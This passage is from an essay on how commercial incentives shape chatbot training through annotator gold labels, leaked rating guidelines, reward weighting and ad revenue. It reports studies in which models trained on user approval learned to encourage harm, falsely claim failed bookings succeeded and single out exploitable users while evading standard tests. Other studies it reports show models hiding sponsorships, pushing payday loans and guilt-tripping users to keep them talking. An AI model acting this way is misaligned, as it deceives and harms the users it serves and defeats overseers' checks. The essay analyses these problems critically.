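| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | Mostly error, so a majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither method | Part of the finding, so the company should keep the percentages |
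| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither method | A real dispute, to settle by a fair procedure |

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that in training InstructGPT, "we are aligning to our preferences", and they answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When hiring annotators, they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off. But they also told annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that annotators could read this as a request to apply company policy, their own opinion or the community's standards. The resulting data probably mixed judgments based on all three.

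Coyne thinks extension suits questions of style, where a company has a legitimate say over its own product, and it leaves the developers clearly responsible for the result. It becomes misleading when a company hires people who agree with it, corrects them when they don't, and then presents their verdicts as the public's. Annotators can speak for the public only if they are independent of the company, and selecting and correcting them in this way removes that independence. If the model later does harm, the company can also shift some of the blame to the annotators, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

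Misleading people about the annotators' role makes ethics capture harder to detect, because annotators who follow a guideline written to protect sales produce data that look like the opinions of ordinary people. It is not itself ethics capture, since a company might do it without any commercial aim.

### How gold labels can reverse a majority

In an invented example, a company sells a companion chatbot that sometimes says it will be lonely when a user wants to end a conversation. The company asks 100 annotators about such replies. Sixty judge them harmful because they make people feel guilty for leaving, and 40 judge them acceptable.

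The company has mixed test questions into the work, and the gold label for this kind of answer is "acceptable". It retrains or drops annotators whose ratings don't match the gold labels. Suppose 45 of the 60 learn to mark the answer as acceptable, ten refuse and lose the work, and five keep rating as they did before because they have seen few test questions. That leaves 90 annotators, 85 of whom now mark the answer as acceptable.

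To see what the reward model learns, suppose the company also asks them to compare the lonely reply with a plain goodbye. Those who mark the lonely reply as acceptable prefer it, and the others prefer the goodbye. The two formulas from the first section then give these results, if the starting model gave both replies equally often:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who mark the lonely reply as acceptable | 40 of 100 (40%) | 85 of 90 (94%) |
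| Chance that two annotators agree | 52% | 89% |
| Score of the lonely reply minus score of the goodbye | −0.41 | +2.83 |
| How often the ideal trained model gives the lonely reply, with β = 1 | 40% | 94% |

With β = 0.1, the same correction raises the lonely reply's share from about 2% of cases to nearly all of them. Aggregating annotators' verdicts can have a similar effect. If the company takes the majority verdict of five annotators on each answer of this kind, about two-thirds of the majority verdicts are "harmful" before the correction and fewer than one in 500 are afterwards.

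The 45 annotators may have changed their answers without changing their minds. The comparisons look the same either way, so the reward model learns that people like the lonely reply. The company can now truthfully report that its annotators agree 89% of the time, which a reader would reasonably take as a sign of good data.

The same procedure would have improved the data if the question had been about the dose of a medicine and a pharmacist had written the gold label, because 60 people out of 100 can be wrong about a dose. Coyne allows for a similar case, in which the designers want annotators to report the facts or the community's views accurately. Whether a gold label is suspicious therefore depends on who wrote it and on what grounds. An auditor would want to see the written reason for the label, the annotators' first answers and the number of people the company dropped. In the example,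 those records would show that 60 people objected. They would also help to show whether the company chose the label because lonely replies keep users talking or because the annotators had misread a rule.

### What leaked guidelines contain

Companies seldom publish their full rating guidelines, so much of the evidence comes from leaks. The best-known case is Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Reuters reported on the document in August 2025, and Global News ran the investigation as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

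Meta allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. They could also write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and falsely claim that a living member of the British royal family had a disease, as long as they added that the claim was untrue. Other rules prohibited the chatbots from, for example, encouraging users to break the law or giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice.

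Meta noted in the document that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But an annotator who marked a romantic reply to a child as a violation would have been wrong by the company's standard, just as the 60 annotators are wrong in the invented example. It is unknown whether, or how often, this happened. In September 2025, US Senator Markey (2025) asked Meta for the document and for an account of how the company had approved it, chosen the examples and used them in development.

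Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the examples involving children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the new version.

Several departments had approved the document, and filings from a later court case make error a less convincing explanation, though an error is possible in a document of that length. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against Meta. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and its global safety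 head agreed. According to notes from a February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to frame its position around "choice and non-censorship". In March, one employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls but the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

Meta's staff had raised closely related risks well over a year before the guidelines became public. The messages are weaker evidence of motive. Zuckerberg wrote none of them, the state chose which ones to file, and Meta accuses it of cherry-picking. Meta also points to a message saying that he wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. The reason attributed to him was free choice, and none of the messages that Reuters quotes mentions revenue. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global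 policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. A company in that position would plausibly also see what it stood to lose from a strict rule, but this is a guess. Meta had a stated policy and loosened it in the guidelines, which answers the first two questions in the working definition of ethics capture, but the third, about commercial interest, remains open.

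The guidelines were only part of the problem. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that a New York University professor at the New Mexico trial cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke the company's own content policies almost two-thirds of the time. The verdict doesn't settle the question of motive either. The jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused and returned a $375 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

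There is evidence of both a political and a commercial motive at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, published in February 2025, describes a training document for the "tutors" who rate answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot. xAI told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and gave them sample answers marked as either a "shining example" or a violation of its principles. These samples work much like gold labels. If a user asked whether white people can be affected by racism, the right answer was "a hard yes", and a reply that described the effects of racism on marginalised groups was a violation.

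Four workers thought the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one of them thought it was designed to filter out left-leaning tutors. If so, the training would shape feedback by selecting who gives it as well as by instructing them. Another worker, with previous industry experience, called it "very normal work". Some of the rules were unobjectionable, such as the one against claiming that both sides have merit when they don't.

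If Musk simply wanted Grok to share his opinions, then xAI passed off his judgment as neutrality. That would be a serious fault, but not ethics capture in the sense used here, because an owner's political preference is not a commercial interest. The two motives are hard to separate, though. Otto Kässi, a former University of Oxford researcher, told Business Insider that the approach set Grok apart from other chatbots and that "there seems to be an audience for it". If the stance started to drive customers away, xAI's response would show which motive was stronger.

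It is also unclear how much the tutors' ratings contributed to Grok's politics. In New York Times tests that The Decoder summarised, a version of Grok for businesses gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions. That version lacks the standing instructions that xAI adds to the public one, so much of the slant probably came from those instructions. A company can change them in minutes without involving annotators.

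The commercial motive is clearer in xAI's handling of sexual material. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, found that xAI had originally advised workers on several teams to skip such material so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025, the company had changed this guidance. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine, and another employee's team regularly trained Grok's audio recognition on sexually explicit conversations. Around the same time, Musk was promoting a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to the chatbot.

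xAI had a safeguard with an ethical purpose and dropped it while its owner was pressing for more usage, which fits the definition of ethics capture better than anything in Meta's documents. The evidence comes largely from former employees, and the Post withheld most of their names. No published memo gives usage as the reason for the change. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions.

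In OpenAI's leaked guidelines, by contrast, an ethical aim reached the annotators intact. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several possible answers. They train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human-like. Flattery and a human-like manner probably both keep people talking, so these instructions may well reduce usage. However, OpenAI also has a commercial reason for them, because several lawsuits blame an overly sycophantic model for users' suicides. One guide calls for an "appropriately warm" style, so someone has to decide where warmth becomes flattery. If OpenAI corrects the annotators on that point, its corrections will matter more than the guide.

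### Time, pay and the pressure to agree

Good guidelines are not much use to annotators who have no time to apply them or can't safely disagree with the company. The most detailed account of these pressures is Varsha Bansal's September 2025 Guardian article on Google's raters, which the sociologist Casilli (2025) reproduces in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Bansal spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate Google's chatbot Gemini and its AI-written search summaries.

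One rater's time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. Another worker's supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Earlier, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, Bloomberg saw documents with deadlines as short as three minutes, according to an excerpt on OSNews.

Short deadlines affect some criteria more than others. An annotator can recognise a friendly tone in seconds, but checking a claim about chemotherapy takes much longer. A company that cuts the time per task therefore shifts the ratings towards qualities that are easy to see, even if the guideline still puts accuracy first. Saving money on ratings is a commercial interest, so this could be ethics capture if the company knew that accuracy was suffering and kept the deadlines short anyway.

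In December 2024, Google also told contractors that they could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise, even those about healthcare. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. In Coyne's terms, Google wanted evidence about facts from people who had just said they couldn't provide it. The notes would help if Google gave those ratings less weight, but the article doesn't establish whether it did.

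When two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus. According to one worker, the more domineering of the two "bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told the Guardian that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation tend to sway such decisions. These meetings raise the recorded agreement, as gold labels do, but the result depends on personality instead of company policy.

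The raters also described looser rules on harmful content. Under guidelines that GlobalLogic issued in April 2025, Gemini could repeat hate speech, sexually explicit material or lies that the user had supplied, but could not generate them itself. Google replied that its hate speech policies had not changed. In December 2024, however, it had added an exception to its prohibited-use policy for cases in which substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. An innocent explanation for such a rule is that a chatbot that can't repeat a slur can't translate a racist letter for the person who received it. Adio Dinika, a researcher quoted in the article, sees a pattern of safety giving way to profit, but the article contains no internal record of why the rule changed.

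Google replied more broadly that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, the ratings are not a reward signal in the strict sense. But a company that uses ratings to measure quality will presumably also use them to choose between versions of a model, so a distorted rating can still affect what users get.

Pay and job insecurity make it harder for raters to resist the guidelines. GlobalLogic's raters start at $16 to $21 an hour, and the company made rolling layoffs during 2025. People in poorer countries who label data for AI usually earn less and have fewer alternatives. In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada studied such workers on three online platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing company in Argentina. They read 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers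 and clients. They found that the instructions reflected the clients' worldview, and that insecure work and economic dependence made workers obey them. The study covers data work in general and predates most chatbot training, but chatbot raters have the same incentive, because someone who may lose the work after missing a few gold labels has good reason to guess what the client wants.

### When annotators have no settled opinion

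Annotators may often have no opinions for a company to override, although the argument so far has assumed that they do. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a long-standing finding in survey research that people readily answer questions on which they have no real view. It tests for this in PRISM and PluriHarms, two research datasets in which people score items from 0 to 100.

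The researchers compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found inconsistent scores in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because the researchers judged that the items in more than half of its pairs differed in how harmful they were. Among the 281 PluriHarms pairs that differed only in wording, about 17% had scores more than 30 points apart. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm, and scored a reworded version 0.

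PRISM also contained 44 cases in which someone had scored the same exchange differently on separate occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of them as showing no real opinion. In one of these, an annotator scored the chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as opinions formed on the spot, including one person's scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These cases were picked because the scores conflicted, so the proportions don't apply to feedback in general. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

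Inconsistent annotators' errors did not cancel out in PluriHarms, where the more consistent half rated content about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A company could therefore make its model stricter or more permissive by choosing which annotators to exclude, and describe either choice as quality control. It is still unknown, as the researchers say, whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

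Companies can fairly cite these results as a reason to check their annotators, because nobody should train a medical chatbot on ratings from someone who scores the same greeting 10 and 100. They can do this without gold labels by showing annotators the same item twice, or reworded, and comparing each annotator's two answers instead of comparing them with the company's own. This detects carelessness without penalising annotators who disagree with the company. It would not detect annotators who reliably apply different meanings of "helpful", such as informative or emotionally supportive. The check also has to come before any retraining, because annotators who have learned the gold labels will be consistent too.

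Weak opinions probably also give guidelines more influence. Neither dataset tested this, but an annotator with no firm view of lonely chatbots has little reason to reject the label "acceptable". The company would then be supplying the annotator's judgment more than suppressing it, and calling the result the public's preference would still be misleading.

### Replacing the annotators with a model

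Using AI feedback instead of human ratings avoids several of these problems. The judging model doesn't depend on the work for income, isn't swayed by a domineering colleague, and can apply a long guideline to every answer without a 15-minute timer.

The company influences feedback through the instructions it writes. CBS News describes developers writing detailed manuals of their preferred ethical stances, which human reviewers or AI systems then use to evaluate answers. If a manual lets a chatbot flirt with children, replacing the human reviewers with a model doesn't correct the manual. Coyne argues that written principles for AI feedback usually contain more of the designers' own preferences than the thin instructions that human annotators tend to get. The judging model also affects the ratings, because it interprets words such as "harmful" based on its training text, which may reflect community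 standards, independent moral thinking or both. The company can still check the model's verdicts against its own gold labels and rewrite the instructions until the verdicts match. Coyne suggests that if a representative public body wrote the principles, as in Anthropic's experiment with 1,000 Americans, the judging model would extend that body's judgment instead of the company's.

An outside reviewer with access to the judging model could change one sentence of its written instructions, run it on the same answers again and count how many verdicts changed. This would measure how a rule written for commercial reasons affects the feedback, and it would be far cheaper than hiring a second workforce. But the company has to provide the instructions and the model, and if it refuses, there are fewer people who might leak them. Annotators and other workers supplied much of what the public knows about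 the guidelines at Google and xAI.

AI feedback also removes people's chance to object. In the invented example, the company had to retrain or drop 55 annotators to get the data it wanted, which would have left some trace in its records. With a judging model, it could write that lonely replies are acceptable and get near-complete agreement on the first day, without finding out that most people thought those replies were harmful.

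## How user approval, usage and revenue enter the reward

Companies can train a chatbot on signals from its users as well as on judgments by annotators and other models. These signals include whether users press a thumbs-up button, keep talking, come back the next day, renew a subscription or click on an advertisement. For example, when training its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days.

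Companies have to pay annotators, but users give feedback for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user feedback also suits a company's commercial interests, because satisfied users tend to use the product more.

### How weights settle a conflict

Training needs a single number for each answer, so engineers add the signals together:

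R = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Here rᵢ is the answer's score on one signal, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives that signal. R then replaces r in the training formula. Even if the company's specification puts honesty before pleasing the user, the weights determine which one the chatbot learns to favor when the signals conflict.

Suppose the company scores replies to the café owner on two signals. One measures how well a reply meets the company's written standard, which asks for candour, and the other predicts whether the user will approve. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the standard and 0.4 on approval. The flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the standard has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

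honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two replies score equally at w = 0.375, and the flattering reply scores higher above that weight. The chatbot's behaviour starts to change well below 0.375. The table shows this for an ideal trained model with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities.

| Weight on approval (w) | Honest reply's total | Flattering reply's total | How often the model flatters |
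|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 20% |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 73% |

At w = 0.2, the company can truthfully say that its reward ranks the honest reply first. But one café owner in five gets the flattering reply, about four times as many as before the company added the approval signal.

The weights determine how much extra approval a reply needs to make up for a lower score on the written standard. At w = 0.2, a gain of 0.4 on approval offsets a loss of 0.1 on the written standard. This trade-off also depends on how the company scales each signal. If engineers double all the approval scores, the flattering reply overtakes the honest one at w = 0.23 instead of 0.375. Loosening the rating guideline has a similar effect. If the flattering reply's score on the written standard rises to 0.7 under the looser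 guideline, with the original approval scores, it overtakes the honest one at w = 0.17. An auditor who checks only whether the weights have changed would miss both changes.

The company could avoid this trade-off by rejecting every reply that scores below a floor of 0.7 on the written standard, then choosing among the rest by user approval. The flattering reply, at 0.5, would be rejected no matter how much weight the company gave to approval. The company would still choose the floor and the guideline behind the score, but a reply's popularity could no longer make up for its lack of candour.

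User approval is still a legitimate training signal because users often know better than an annotator whether the chatbot understood their question or fixed their problem. A company that ignored their reactions would lose that information.

### Training on thumbs-up

Early evidence suggested that approval favours agreement. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that five leading chatbots tended to agree with users' existing beliefs. They also found, in existing comparison data, that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. This second finding concerned the feedback itself and did not establish how much of the chatbots' sycophancy came from feedback training and how much from the text they had learned from earlier. Williams and colleagues still considered that unclear a year later.

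Williams and colleagues directly tested the effect of training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave it a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Before the next round, the researchers trained it towards the kind of answer that had earned approval.

Some simulated users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and some were undecided about trying something harmful for the first time. Others asked political questions or wanted to book a ticket. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted encouragement, even towards theft and violence, and to agree with extreme political views. In the ticket conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned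 to claim that the booking had worked or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

In these first tests, all the simulated users gave feedback that the model could exploit. The researchers accepted that this was unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, where many people value hard truths. They therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

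An outside reviewer who sampled conversations at random would mostly see good behaviour and could miss the capture. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none in the 2% version.

The obvious remedies didn't work well either. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of it, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had a second model discard harmful conversations before training. That stopped the first model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk people out of booking, which the second model was less likely to detect. A company could adopt both remedies in good faith and end up with better test results and a model that still manipulates some of its users.

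The researchers wrote the simulated users, including the ones who reward harm, so the experiment shows what training does with such feedback but not how often real people give it. They also suggest that this is less likely with paid annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves, particularly to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

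### When people prefer the worse adviser

Real people also reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They gave the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, hidden instructions to treat the participant's conduct as justified in some conversations and unjustified in others. The experiment therefore shows an effect of prompting, not of training.

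Participants who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The pattern was the same in a separate study, in which 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict that someone else had described online and read a single reply.

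These figures probably overstate the commercial reward for flattery. The hidden instructions for the less agreeable version described the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and most people would not go back to an adviser like that. A tactful chatbot that brought up the other person's side might have done as well as the flatterer, which would matter to a company that wants both candour and loyal customers. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

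A more robust finding is that people didn't recognise the flattery. They described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. The company therefore can't tell from a thumbs-up whether a user received good advice or merely pleasant advice, and collecting more ratings won't help.

Chatbots already flatter users a good deal without being told to. Cheng and colleagues report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure comes from the version of their paper published in *Science* in 2026, which includes three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the preprint, they also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

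A rule against false statements would help only partly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user who is undecided between a true belief and a false one. In each round, the user voices an opinion, and the chatbot, which has two pieces of evidence, responds with one piece. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever evidence, real or invented, best supports that opinion.

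The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false belief. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but about half did with one that was always sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the number of users misled, but it could still mislead them by choosing which truths to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but did not solve the problem.

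The simulation shows how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. It is still relevant to what a company's written standard should measure. A chatbot could truthfully tell the café owner about the busy street, the good reviews of a similar café and the owner's years of experience, but never mention the rent. If the standard scores only the accuracy of the chatbot's statements, this reply gets full marks for honesty and a high approval score, so the two signals show no conflict.

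### Training for sales, votes and likes

Approval is only a rough guide to revenue, and a company could train on sales or engagement instead. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

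The table gives the results for the second variant. The first column of figures shows how often the simulated people preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. The other two columns show how often a judging model found misleading claims in sales pitches, or disinformation in the other texts.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
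|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

This is an effect of training, and it mostly supports the worry. Harmful content, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales texts in 56% of 925 comparisons.

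However, the paper's headline figures make the effect sound larger than it is. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, but from a low base, and the judging model still found none in more than 95% of the posts. Success and dishonesty also did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but barely sold better, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading. The main comparison is with the model before this training, so some of the increase might come from further training of any kind.

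A company that trained on sales would have to measure honesty separately for each product and each model, because it couldn't predict whether the training would make a model more or less honest. It would also have to take small increases in deception seriously. A rise in misleading pitches from 2.3% to 2.6% looks negligible in a test, but at a million pitches a day it adds roughly 3,000 misleading pitches daily.

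### Keeping people from leaving

Companies can also use conversation length as a signal. Irvine and colleagues (2023) described how the companion app Chai trained its chatbots to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how such apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, including Chai, Replika and Character.ai. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the reply.

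Of the replies to 1,200 farewells, 37% used emotional pressure. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving or implied that the user couldn't go, and others hinted that the user would miss something interesting, such as a selfie. In controlled experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment.

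The audit is evidence about product design, but it can't show how much of the apps' behavior comes from training rather than from hidden instructions or habits the models picked up from human writing. The experiments show that if a company did put conversation length into the reward, a chatbot would score higher for a guilt trip even when the user replied angrily, because the reply makes the conversation longer.

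Manipulative replies might still be bad for business. In the last experiment, they made people more inclined to give up the app and to complain about it to others. A company that measured only conversation length would see the gain at once but the loss only months later, and might never connect the two. De Freitas and colleagues present this as a problem for managers, and it is one of the better reasons to expect some companies to restrain themselves.

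This delay is a general problem with training on users' reactions. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies train on immediate satisfaction partly because they rarely find out what happened afterwards. The café owner gives a thumbs-up within seconds, but nobody knows whether the café will survive until a year later, and by then the outcome also depends on the weather, the coffee and the landlord. An engineer who wanted to reward good advice would have few such outcomes to train on, and could not easily tell which sentence of which conversation had caused them.

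On this account, a company can end up with a reward that favours flattery without anyone choosing that. Anderson and colleagues add that retention targets and usage-based charges make the problem worse, because they reward further conversation even when the user would be better off with less. They propose that companies offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being, using measures such as regret and progress towards the user's own goals. The mode would be optional, to avoid paternalism. But the people who most need candid advice may be the least likely to turn the mode on, and the company could keep training the default mode for approval.

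### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives companies another reason to care how long people talk and what they do next. OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that, at launch, people could avoid ads by paying for a Plus or Pro subscription or by accepting fewer free messages a day. OpenAI matches ads to users based on the content of their conversations, but says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. When it announced its plans in January, it also promised to label ads and keep them separate from answers, to keep conversations private from advertisers, and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

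OpenAI's ad business grew quickly, and by 31 August the company reported that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Other companies make advertising money from AI too. Google shows ads with its AI-written search summaries and chooses them partly based on the summary's text. Microsoft has ad formats for its Copilot assistant. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads in its apps.

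OpenAI's promise about answers is a useful benchmark, and it plainly rules out an advertiser paying for a recommendation. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes a more sinister version, in which a political party pays to influence a chatbot's political answers, and cites evidence that AI models are at least as persuasive as people.

Ad revenue could affect a model's answers even if no advertiser asked for it. Someone who is encouraged to open a café will need a loan, an oven and an accountant, and companies will pay to advertise all three. They won't need any of these if a warning about the rent leads them to give up the plan. A company that chose between two versions of a model by comparing ad revenue might therefore pick the more encouraging one, even if the model had no information about the advertisers. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for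 time spent covers part of this risk, as does the rule on revenue it added to the Model Spec in 2025.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the week the ads appeared and explained her reasons in a *New York Times* essay. She worried that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs thinking it had no ulterior motive, and that ads built on those disclosures could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not consider advertising wrong in itself. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the revenue would give the company a strong incentive to override its own rules. She compared this with Facebook's early promises about users' control of their data.

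This is an argument about ethics capture in almost exactly the sense used here, because its premise is that the stated aim is sincere and its conclusion is that a commercial interest will erode it. The growth of the ad business since then neither confirms nor refutes that prediction. Evidence for it would be a change in the principles, or in how OpenAI enforces them, that followed pressure for revenue.

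One reply to Hitzig is that subscriptions create much the same temptation, since a company funded by monthly fees also wants people to come back and renew. That is true, but with a flat fee, extra messages use computing power and earn nothing directly, whereas with ads each one is another chance to sell something. Another reply is that without ads, many people would have no good chatbot at all. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this point in February 2026 when responding to a rival's campaign against advertising, and said that OpenAI would never run ads of the kind the campaign depicted.

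The rival was Anthropic, which had announced that Claude would remain free of ads. It argued that even ads kept apart from the answers would give it a reason to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. The argument is sound, and it is also good marketing for a company that earns its money from businesses and subscribers. Anthropic gave up less by refusing ads than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would. It also left itself room to change its mind, and said it would explain why if it did.

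Hitzig proposed ways to fund free access without relying on the company's self-restraint. Businesses that profit from AI could subsidise it, an independent body with binding powers could oversee the use of conversations for advertising, or a trust or cooperative could control users' data on their behalf. The second and third would let the company keep its ad business but prevent it from relaxing the rules on its own.

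### When the sponsor is in the prompt

Several experiments have tested what a chatbot does when the company running it wants one thing and the user another. In *Of Models and Tin Men*, an early example, Phelps and Ranson (2023) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act in a customer's best interests but also to maximise the profits of the oil company Shell. The customer wanted an electric car but was open to other kinds, and the models sometimes bought a petrol one.

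In a much larger test, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The site's instructions, which came before the customer's message, encouraged but did not require the model to favour those airlines. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much.

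Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended that flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

Defenders could say the models were just doing their job, because a human travel agent on commission might recommend the same flight and OpenAI's specification gives business customers authority over users. The result shows how much power a chatbot's operator has, but recommending an expensive flight to someone who can see both prices is a fairly minor offence.

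The models' behavior in two other tests is harder to defend. In one, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. All the models brought up a sponsored flight at least sometimes, and when they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the better models in the first test, hid the sponsorship almost every time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so all of these replies would have passed a check for factual accuracy.

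In the other test, a customer in serious financial difficulty asked for advice, and the operator's instructions told the model to promote payday lenders, which are expensive and tend to trap people in debt, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the loans in at most 1% of trials, but the nine other models did so in at least 60%. Following instructions is a poor excuse for this, because a model that read the condition carefully would have had good reason not to promote the loans at all.

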